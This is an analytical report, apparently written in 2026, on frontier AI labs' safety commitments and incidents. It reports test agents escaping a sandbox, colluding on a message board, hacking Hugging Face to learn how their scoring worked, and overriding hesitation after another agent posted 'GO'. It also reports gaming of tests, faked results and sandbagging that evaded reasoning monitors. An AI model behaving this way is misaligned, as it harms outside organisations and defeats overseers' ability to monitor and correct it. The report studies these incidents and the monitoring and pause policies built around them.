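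| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, connected it to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

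Hugging Face had therefore announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to connect its own agents to it.

### Why the agents did it

Some of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

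Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But after reading a public paper about ExploitGym, they treated the codes as insufficient, because the paper suggested that the scoring program would also check how an agent had obtained its code. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

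OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents searching for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention. If the agents had been searching only for the answers, a company could protect outsiders by keeping the answers off the internet, but if they were looking for clues about the scoring, any site that might hold one could become a target.

OpenAI also accepts that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded some of this. Agents also took on one another's goals. One hesitated because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, so training had not removed every ethical limit, but their refusals didn't stop the others.

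The remaining cause was OpenAI's choice not to monitor these tests with its programs that read agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used those programs on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding work. Business Today reported that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its newer monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

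That replay probably makes the monitoring look better than it would have been in July, since OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and on 27 June staff had investigated an alert and let the test continue. Outsiders haven't checked this part of the history. OpenAI set the scope of the independent investigation, which left out the May events, the safeguards and the company's own response.

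### Did OpenAI break a written commitment?

OpenAI did not break any rule about release, because it was only testing the models. It is less clear whether the testing counted as "large-scale internal deployment", which requires safeguards against misalignment when a model is rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol that rating, and describes the research model as comparable in scale.

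The framework doesn't define the phrase. OpenAI could say that a test isn't a deployment, and that it has to test models with safeguards off to learn what they can do. That is a good reason to switch off refusals and misuse filters but a poor reason to leave out monitoring, because a program that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't lower the agent's score. Running tens of thousands of agents on company servers also creates the danger the rule describes, whether or not it is called deployment.

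Even if the rule applied, OpenAI could have argued that the sandbox satisfied it by keeping the agents away from any system they could harm. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox. But by 5 July, staff knew that the service inside the sandbox had been compromised, which made that argument very weak.

The framework also requires OpenAI, if it finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, to check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI investigated, removed a shared password, blocked the known routes and rebuilt the service. But it restarted the tests within two days, still without the monitors, and the leaders handling the incident didn't yet understand that the agents had been cooperating. It had repaired particular flaws without asking whether the sandbox was enough on its own. This is the strongest ground for saying that OpenAI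 broke its commitment, although the framework doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, and OpenAI could reply that it carried one out.

A model can meet the Critical threshold through new kinds of attack on hardened targets. The research model had just found unknown flaws and used them against a real company, with no human directing it. In August, OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability, and it later called Astra the first model it had placed at that level. By the same reasoning, the research model was a strong candidate in July. The lower rating can be defended on the grounds that hundreds of agents worked together with a great deal of computing power, and that Hugging Face may not count as hardened. OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights, which had much the same practical effect as a halt. But it hasn't published an assessment that would let outsiders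 judge the rating.

OpenAI probably fell short of its promise to review failing safeguards, and it defeated the purpose of its rule on internal use. Both commitments are worded loosely enough that neither failure is a clear breach.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then let projects resume one by one. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

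In the same announcement, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, the rule covers every use of tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took days to reach Hugging Face's servers, but it might be too slow for a faster attack.

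On 20 September, a real incident tested the new system when a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. Business Today reported that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is stronger evidence that the monitor works than the replay was, because OpenAI hadn't been able to prepare it for this particular escape. The incident is also evidence against OpenAI's network isolation, which the company had spent August strengthening.

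OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's November safety post. Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet.

On 28 September, while training was stopped, OpenAI wrote that documentation for frontier training runs would ideally be a full safety case, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. It called this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. A training run is meant to produce a model unlike any earlier one, so its safety case can't draw on a long record of similar models the way a bridge's can draw on similar bridges.

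A project that Apollo Research began at OpenAI in November suggests what a safety case for training would have to establish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward the model for working against its developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that its reasoning would reveal an attempt. Tests of Astra already cast doubt on the last claim, since a monitor that read only the model's reasoning missed most cases of deliberate underperformance.

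On 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews before internal use and before release. It also has a new central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Any research task in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. If the central system fails, it blocks all frontier research models until it is working again. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if the monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Under that rule, the decision of 27 June would not have been left to the on-call staff.

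Once staff start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet and to the company's internal messages, code and infrastructure, so OpenAI can no longer depend mainly on isolation. It relies more on the model behaving well and on monitors catching it when it doesn't.

These measures differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the company.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Published commitment in the Preparedness Framework |
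| The pauses of August and September | Decisions made for the occasion, which set no trigger for another pause |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools | Company requirement that OpenAI announced in a blog post |
| Pausing work within 30 minutes of a serious alert | What OpenAI expects of its staff |
| Safety cases for agents in research | Internal requirement that OpenAI says it is still codifying |
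| Training without live internet, and the 35-second stop | Current practice |

Only the first row comes from the framework. OpenAI promised in August to add the newer safeguards to the framework, but until then it can drop them without amending the document that outsiders use to judge the company. OpenAI could give several of these safeguards legal force in California by writing them into the framework that the state requires it to publish and follow.

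### Anthropic's test breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. The tests dated back to April and were misconfigured. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Meta had disclosed a similar incident.

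Anthropic's breaches were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but in one respect they are harder to excuse, because they happened when the people running the tests misconfigured them, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Having a second person check the settings would have cost very little and might have caught the mistake. Anthropic also seems to have missed some of the breaches for months. The breaches triggered no commitment about dangerous cyber abilities, because the RSP has no cyber threshold.

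Anthropic's statements in August are hard to reconcile. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These measures were narrower than OpenAI's pause and were a sensible precaution, but they suggest that Anthropic was less sure of its guardrails than it had sounded twelve days earlier.

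### The Medicare portal and the duty to warn

ITPro lists the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after July. In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to the site, a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day that it linked the break-in to its agents.

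The case for a duty to warn is strong. OpenAI's models had created the danger, so the exception Choi describes for defendants who actively increase a risk applies. The government couldn't protect itself against an intrusion it didn't know about. A warning would have taken almost no effort, and it would have let the portal's operators close the way in, check which records were exposed and tell patients if necessary.

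OpenAI might say that it needed time to confirm what had happened, and that false alarms waste recipients' time. A company searching months of records could find many doubtful cases. These reasons could justify a delay of hours or a few days, but they are less persuasive for a delay of several weeks, because OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later.

Negligence law might provide no remedy for OpenAI's delay in giving warning. A plaintiff would have to show that an earlier warning would have prevented an injury. An injury in June or July could support a claim about the intrusion, but not about OpenAI's silence in August. If nobody misused the access after OpenAI learned of it, the late warning caused no injury that a court could compensate. The government's cost of investigating might be purely economic loss, for which courts often refuse to award damages.

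OpenAI's written commitments don't require it to tell outsiders that a model has entered their systems. The Preparedness Framework promises to publish test results and safeguards for major releases, but it has no rule about this kind of notice. A useful rule would set a deadline that starts when the company has good reason to suspect an intrusion, because waiting for certainty would reward a slow investigation.

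### What a developer can no longer call unforeseeable

OpenAI would have had some difficulty calling the July attack unforeseeable, even at the time. It had warned in its framework in 2025 that a model with High cyber abilities might get past sandboxing, and its staff had seen agents do so in May. The scale was more surprising, and one of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild". But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact course of events, and by early July OpenAI could have foreseen an agent attacking an outsider's computers.

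Since then, no frontier developer can plausibly say it didn't expect an agent to leave a test and attack a third party unprompted. Nor can it assume that separated agents will stay separate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that the companies can no longer guarantee containment. If so, reasonable care has to include detecting and stopping escapes as well as trying to prevent them.

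Under Hand's formula, this knowledge can determine whether skipping monitoring is negligent. Suppose Larkfield plans a hacking test that uses $5 million of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20%, which would be $1 million for Larkfield. Suppose also that a break-in would do $100 million of harm and that monitoring would prevent nine in ten break-ins. If the chance of a break-in is 0.5%, monitoring avoids an expected loss of $450,000 and isn't worth the cost. At 2%, it avoids $1.8 million, and leaving it out is negligent. Before July, Larkfield might honestly have chosen the lower figure. To defend that figure now, it would have to explain to a jury why its own tests were so much safer than those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

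A developer would also struggle to argue that monitoring is too new to be part of ordinary care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the tug owner was liable for not supplying radios that most of the industry did not use. OpenAI was already using its monitors on other work.

A developer might still argue that it could not have foreseen that a model would leave no sign of its plans in its written reasoning and so get past a monitor that reads little else. That defence has been weakening since September, when OpenAI published test results showing that Astra could sometimes do this.

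## The promise to pause, and decisions to hold a model back

A developer that can foresee serious harm and lacks good enough safeguards can always wait. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do so, but withdrew the general promise in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both held models back that year, mostly without a written rule requiring them to.

### From a promise to a recommendation

The first RSP committed Anthropic to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote much of the policy but kept its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Until March 2025 it also promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had built a model at the current one. It dropped that promise because dangerous abilities don't appear in neat groups. As a result, the promise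 to pause depended, for its last eleven months, partly on tests that Anthropic might not yet have written.

The promise to pause was never absolute. When METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, it suggested an escape clause for a company that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, and still faced reckless competitors. Such a company could continue but would have to tell its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe. In early versions of its RSP, Anthropic also warned that it might loosen its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but many readers still took the policy as a firm promise to stop.

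Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) ended the company's general promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic now recommends that standard for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" it alone.

Anthropic's own plan differs most from its recommendation for a model that could take over AI research. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model show that nobody, including the developer's own chief executive or a team backed by a powerful state, could use it to cause a catastrophe, and that the model has not picked up dangerous goals in training. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious research into security, keep a central record of all critical development activity, systematically test the model's alignment, and publish an account that at least one outsider reviews.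 It could do all of this, find that the model was still unsafe, and continue without breaking the plan.

Several firmer promises remain. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help make known biological weapons. It must publish a roadmap of safety goals, though it calls the goals "not hard commitments". If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because competitors' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison in a Risk Report and get its board's approval.

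In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. The sentence remains in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. Anthropic described the addition as mostly a clarification, which seems right, since the company could consider pausing, decide against it, and still have kept its commitment.

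The rewrite fits poorly with Anthropic's Seoul promise to stop if it can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, because that promise has no exception for a race against careless competitors. Anthropic could reply that it is allowed to base its thresholds on how much its models add to existing danger. But the Seoul promise would then require less of Anthropic as the rest of the industry became more dangerous.

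### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the company's threshold for AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but had not crossed that threshold would not count.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

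A real race is likely to be somewhere in between, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless or secretive. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case. It would also be hard for Anthropic to get the evidence it would need that every competitor is careful. Suppose Larkfield has four competitors and gives each one an 80% chance of being careful. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four are careful is only 41%, which is far too low to count as strong evidence.

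Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down if every competitor did the same. Tech Trenches, a technology blog, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". That description also fits the appendix well in a close race. It would be slightly unfair to the appendix when one company is far ahead of everyone, because that company would have to use up some of its lead.

The trigger may be close. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling, but it applies to overall progress in AI abilities and is measured against the fastest pace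 sustained without much help from AI, so METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed it.

Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, the appendix would probably not have required a delay. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could hardly claim that nobody would soon catch up. There is also no strong evidence that all its competitors have catastrophic risk contained.

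OpenAI's 2025 framework also makes its safeguards depend on competitors, but in the opposite direction.

| | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Anthropic, since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Holds back a dangerous model until its safeguards are sufficient | Has no general duty to hold back a dangerous model |
| What changes this | A competitor releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors are careful |
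| Result | OpenAI may lower its requirements | Anthropic must delay until it meets the relevant standard |
| Limits | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise, OpenAI must announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the competitor | The duty under a clear lead ends when the lead does |
| If competitors' conduct is unclear | The requirements stay in force | No duty to delay arises |

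The bottom row matters most, because companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models. Without that knowledge, OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place, while Anthropic's promise does not apply. OpenAI's commitment is therefore stronger on paper, though OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for relaxing it are met.

### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for the change has four steps:

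1. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do, and not on any one of them.
2. If one careful developer paused, others would carry on with weaker protections.
3. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe, so a company should not promise one in advance.

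Step 1 is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If Larkfield withdraws a model that could help a criminal write a worm, the criminal may use a competitor's. But suppose Larkfield's own test agents have a 2% chance each year of breaking into a hospital, and a competitor's agents have the same. If Larkfield pauses, the yearly chance of at least one such break-in falls from about 4% to 2%, even if the competitor continues. The attack on Hugging Face was of the second kind.

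Events in 2026 give some support to step 2. OpenAI stopped training twice, after its agents had escaped, but Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. However, Anthropic also believes that competitors copy its good practices, and it calls this strategy a race to the top. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's account of how this happens. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

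Even if competitors copy some of Anthropic's commitments, they probably wouldn't copy a pause, because of the cost. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company. But thezvi argues that neither company has fully delivered the employee-like access it promised, because it turned out to be expensive and awkward. If that expense is enough to weaken competitors' commitment, they probably wouldn't accept the greater expense of a long pause.

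Step 3 depends on how long the pause lasts. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley supposes an 80% chance of a good outcome if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a competitor does. On those figures, the careful company would make things worse by stopping permanently, because the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 40%.

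A short delay involves a different trade-off. Suppose it would cut the careful company's own chance of disaster from 20% to 15%, but the company might lose its lead.

| Chance that the delay costs the company its lead | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| No delay | 20% |
| 5% | 16.25% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 27.5% |

The delay is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead is below one in five. A six-week delay might well meet that condition, but a two-year delay almost certainly would not. So the argument is good against an open-ended promise, like the one in the old RSP, but much weaker against a limited one, such as a delay of up to eight weeks whenever a model falls short of the company's own standard. Anthropic went from an open-ended promise to none that would apply in a close race, and the argument doesn't explain why it skipped the options in between.

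The figures also assume that the careful company is much more careful than its competitors. If a competitor's chance of disaster were 22% instead of 40%, the same delay would be worthwhile unless the chance of losing the lead was above 71%. A company that is only slightly safer than its competitors should therefore be much more willing to pause. Any developer can claim to be the careful one, and Anthropic's misconfigured tests are a reason not to rely on its own claim. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and so sees little benefit in Anthropic leading.

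A pause might also lower the risk in a way the four steps leave out. If a leading company gave up money because it thought its own model was dangerous, governments might take the danger more seriously. But the company would probably have to stop before it could prove much. Anthropic was still unsure about its CB-1 threshold more than a year after it first took precautions. A company that paused on such uncertain evidence might persuade nobody, and its next warning would be easier to ignore. If the evidence were clearer, though, the pause might be very persuasive, and a promise to pause would make it harder for executives to talk themselves out of pausing.

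### Why change the promise before it applied?

Anthropic concedes in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, "has not yet arisen". A critic can fairly ask why it didn't keep the promise and invoke an exception if the time came. Its defenders can answer that changing the promise early is more honest, because a company that drops a promise as soon as it becomes hard to keep shows that such promises are worthless. Changing it early also spares safety staff from preparing for protections that the company doesn't expect to achieve in time.

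Another defence is that companies should find it easier to be candid about a model's dangers if doing so doesn't force them to stop work. Under a promise to pause, staff are under pressure to find that a model isn't dangerous. This argument is plausible, but the first real test was not encouraging. Crossing the CB-2 threshold would no longer have stopped Anthropic, yet the company still placed Mythos 5 just below it, on debatable evidence. That verdict may have been right, or a company may have other reasons to avoid the label, such as how customers and governments would react.

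Before he joined Anthropic and worked on the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky had argued that people should expect such revisions. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), he compared if-then commitments to a rough early product that a company releases and then improves. He wrote that mature risk management could take decades to develop, and that AI is moving too fast to wait for it. He suggested that critics focus less on whether a framework is rigorous and more on how often the company revises it, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them.

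This is a sensible way to judge tests and safeguards, which do go out of date, but it suits a promise to stop less well. Such a promise is meant to bind the company when it would prefer to continue, and a company free to revise the promise can do so at exactly that moment. By Karnofsky's standard, Anthropic does well on the number of revisions. It has not settled what it will do if a model is too dangerous and competitors are close, except to say that it will decide at the time.

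In his fullest recent answer, quoted by WPXI, Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is only a remark in an essay and depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, but it sounds firmer than anything in the current RSP because it has no exception for competitors. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such AI safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong.

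Only the first of Amodei's reasons is about competition. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he and his critics mostly disagree about whether such an agreement is possible. If he wouldn't, the argument about careless competitors is not his main reason for refusing to pause.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic was holding back a model in the same month that it withdrew the general promise. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had kept Mythos from general release from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and gave access only to selected organisations, saying it was too dangerous for the public.

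Nothing in the RSP required Anthropic to hold the model back. The policy has no cyber threshold, and for biological weapons it calls for filters and other protections, not for withholding a model. The hold is good evidence for defenders of version 3.0, who can say that Anthropic was careful, at real cost, without a promise forcing it to be. It also shows that the written policy had little to do with what was then the company's most expensive safety decision of the year. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in March with its usual protections, critics could not have pointed to a clause of the RSP that it had broken.

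The February date and the size of the lost lead are Amodei's own account, because outsiders could see that the public had no access but not when the model was ready. The limits on access also did not work perfectly, as Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

### The suspension in June

In June 2026 a government suspended Anthropic's models. Because Anthropic did not choose the suspension, it is no evidence either way about whether the company keeps its promises. The company also cannot end it by changing its mind or its policy, as it could with a voluntary hold.

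An order that stops one developer has the same drawback that Anthropic sees in pausing alone, which is that competitors can carry on. This is a strong argument against stopping one company, whether by order or by promise. It is much weaker against an order that covers every frontier developer in a country, because only competitors abroad could then continue.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that the company had shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

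A published framework came closer to requiring this hold than any other. OpenAI would probably have rated the model Critical for cyberattack, like its predecessor. One way to satisfy the framework is to argue that the model reliably follows instructions, but the tests had undermined that argument. OpenAI could still have relied on monitoring and limited access, as it did with the first Astra. So the framework didn't clearly forbid the release, but it gave OpenAI's staff a written standard that the model appeared not to meet.

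The cost is hard to estimate. OpenAI lost whatever the model would have earned that autumn, but it kept selling new models. It released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in November, and by then reviewers were comparing Google's latest model with another OpenAI product, GPT-6.2 Sol. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra had not appeared on schedule, but the tests behind the decision were internal, so they could not tell how badly the model had failed or whether OpenAI would have released it with slightly better scores.

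### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of data. According to the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, Anthropic had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and weight security than the company then had. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred prompted the decision.

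A delay at this stage prevents harms that a delayed release cannot, because a model that doesn't exist can't have its weights stolen, escape from a test or misbehave inside the company. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to review its training data and reinforcement learning environments. The company also began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic says it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by January.

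The RSP did not require any of this. Anthropic had neither a clear lead nor proof that its competitors were careful, so the delay falls under the sentence about strongly considering a pause. The delay is the best example so far of Anthropic acting on that sentence.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are a few months apart. If two companies were three months apart, six weeks would be almost half the gap. And if METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as a year ago, the company gave up as much progress as it would have made in twelve weeks at last year's pace. The actual loss is probably smaller, because small-scale research continued during the delay and Anthropic can begin the January run with better methods than it had in November. Any loss will become visible only in 2027, when the finished model comes out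 later than it would have without the delay.

Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches points out that a major index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay.

The delay is hard for outsiders to verify. None had seen the original November date, and Tech Trenches argues that none will see the run begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and was moving to later stages of training anyway, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public lie.

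The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before the listing, is better evidence. In it, the company had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there could bring legal penalties, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something changed. But a prospectus can only help to confirm that the company waited. Anthropic alone will decide whether the alignment and security work is good enough to end the delay.

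Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic also held some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) likewise lists paused launches among the company's voluntary measures. The RSP's promise to maintain its protections might require such a hold if the existing filters worked less well on a newer model. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing its main products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

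### The 14-day wait

Anthropic also announced in the November essay that, after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Research on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. He wants legislators to impose a much longer wait on every frontier developer.

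A fixed wait has little effect when models take a long time to build, but the effect grows as build times shrink. If each new model takes ten weeks and depends on help from the one before, a two-week wait stretches the cycle to twelve weeks and slows progress by about a sixth. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace of progress. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff can keep using the previous model during the wait. So for now, Anthropic probably loses little by having its staff use its second-newest model instead of its newest for two weeks.

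The delay gives people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Two weeks may not be enough, since OpenAI had about six weeks between the first warning signs and the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers deliberately looking for trouble might find it sooner.

The exemption is the hardest part to check. Suppose Larkfield's new model writes a program that finds errors in training runs. The program helps safety staff, but it also improves the next model. Larkfield would have to decide whether that counts as safety work, and it would have a commercial reason to say yes. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge which work is exempt. But Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a log of which projects used the model. Such a log would take little work to keep, and it would let an evaluator confirm whether the company did what it said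 it intended to do.

| Hold in 2026 | Did the company's framework require it? | Who chose it | Likely cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | No | Anthropic | Much of a several-month lead, by Amodei's account | That the public had no access, but not when the model was ready |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Arguably | OpenAI | Income from an October release | That it did not appear, but not the test results |
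| Delay of pretraining | No | Anthropic | At least six weeks, less whatever research gained in that time | A statement in the prospectus, but not the dates |
| Hold on some general releases | Possibly, if existing filters had become too weak | Anthropic | Lost sales | Whether the models are on sale |
| 14-day wait | No | Anthropic | Low | Very little without a log |

The table leaves out the suspension in June, which was not the company's decision.

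### Google kept releasing

Google kept up its pace that autumn. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counted four Gemini 4 models in roughly seven weeks: Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and, in November, Neon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* presented Neon mainly as faster and cheaper for demanding work.

Google DeepMind's framework gave it no reason to stop. The framework does not require the company to slow down because the industry is moving fast or because a competitor's agents have escaped. Google could release a model every week and still keep its commitments, as long as it wrote an adequate safety case wherever the framework required one.

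Google bases its public case for Neon's safety on the model's safeguards. According to Free Press Journal, Google says that Neon has the same level of protection as Carbon against severe misuse and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and that Neon passed 99.2% of an internal honesty test. These are the company's own results, and the honesty pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the failures were.

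There is a reasonable defence of carrying on. Neon is a middle-sized model, and Google says it ranks just behind larger, slower ones on a widely used index, so releasing it probably added less new danger than training a much stronger system would have. Google also restricted access to its strongest model. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* says that only a limited number of organisations can use Argon, the most powerful of the four, through a programme called Fairwind. Neon's cybersecurity version is available only through the same programme. Anthropic took much the same precaution with Mythos Preview, and it too kept releasing new models that autumn.

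Google's conduct still matters to the argument about pausing alone. Punto Informatico reports that Neon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on almost every benchmark. A company that stopped for a year amid such competition would very likely fall behind, as Anthropic argues. But Anthropic had already found that it could delay its next training run by six weeks while Google carried on, and it judged the delay worthwhile.

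## Who decides, and who checks

A few people who work for a company decide whether it releases a model or waits. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes rules from OpenAI's framework that allow leadership to decide without the group taking part and the board to reverse a decision or order a different one. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

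Suppose the advisers think a model's safeguards are too weak and the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The advisers can't stop the release, but the board can if it learns of the disagreement in time. If the board steps in a week after the release, it can withdraw the model but can't undo what users have already done with it.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the RSP, make the final decision. After deciding, they send the decision, the risk assessment and any written internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. But the board and the Trust must both approve beforehand if Anthropic is going ahead largely because competitors' models are dangerous too.

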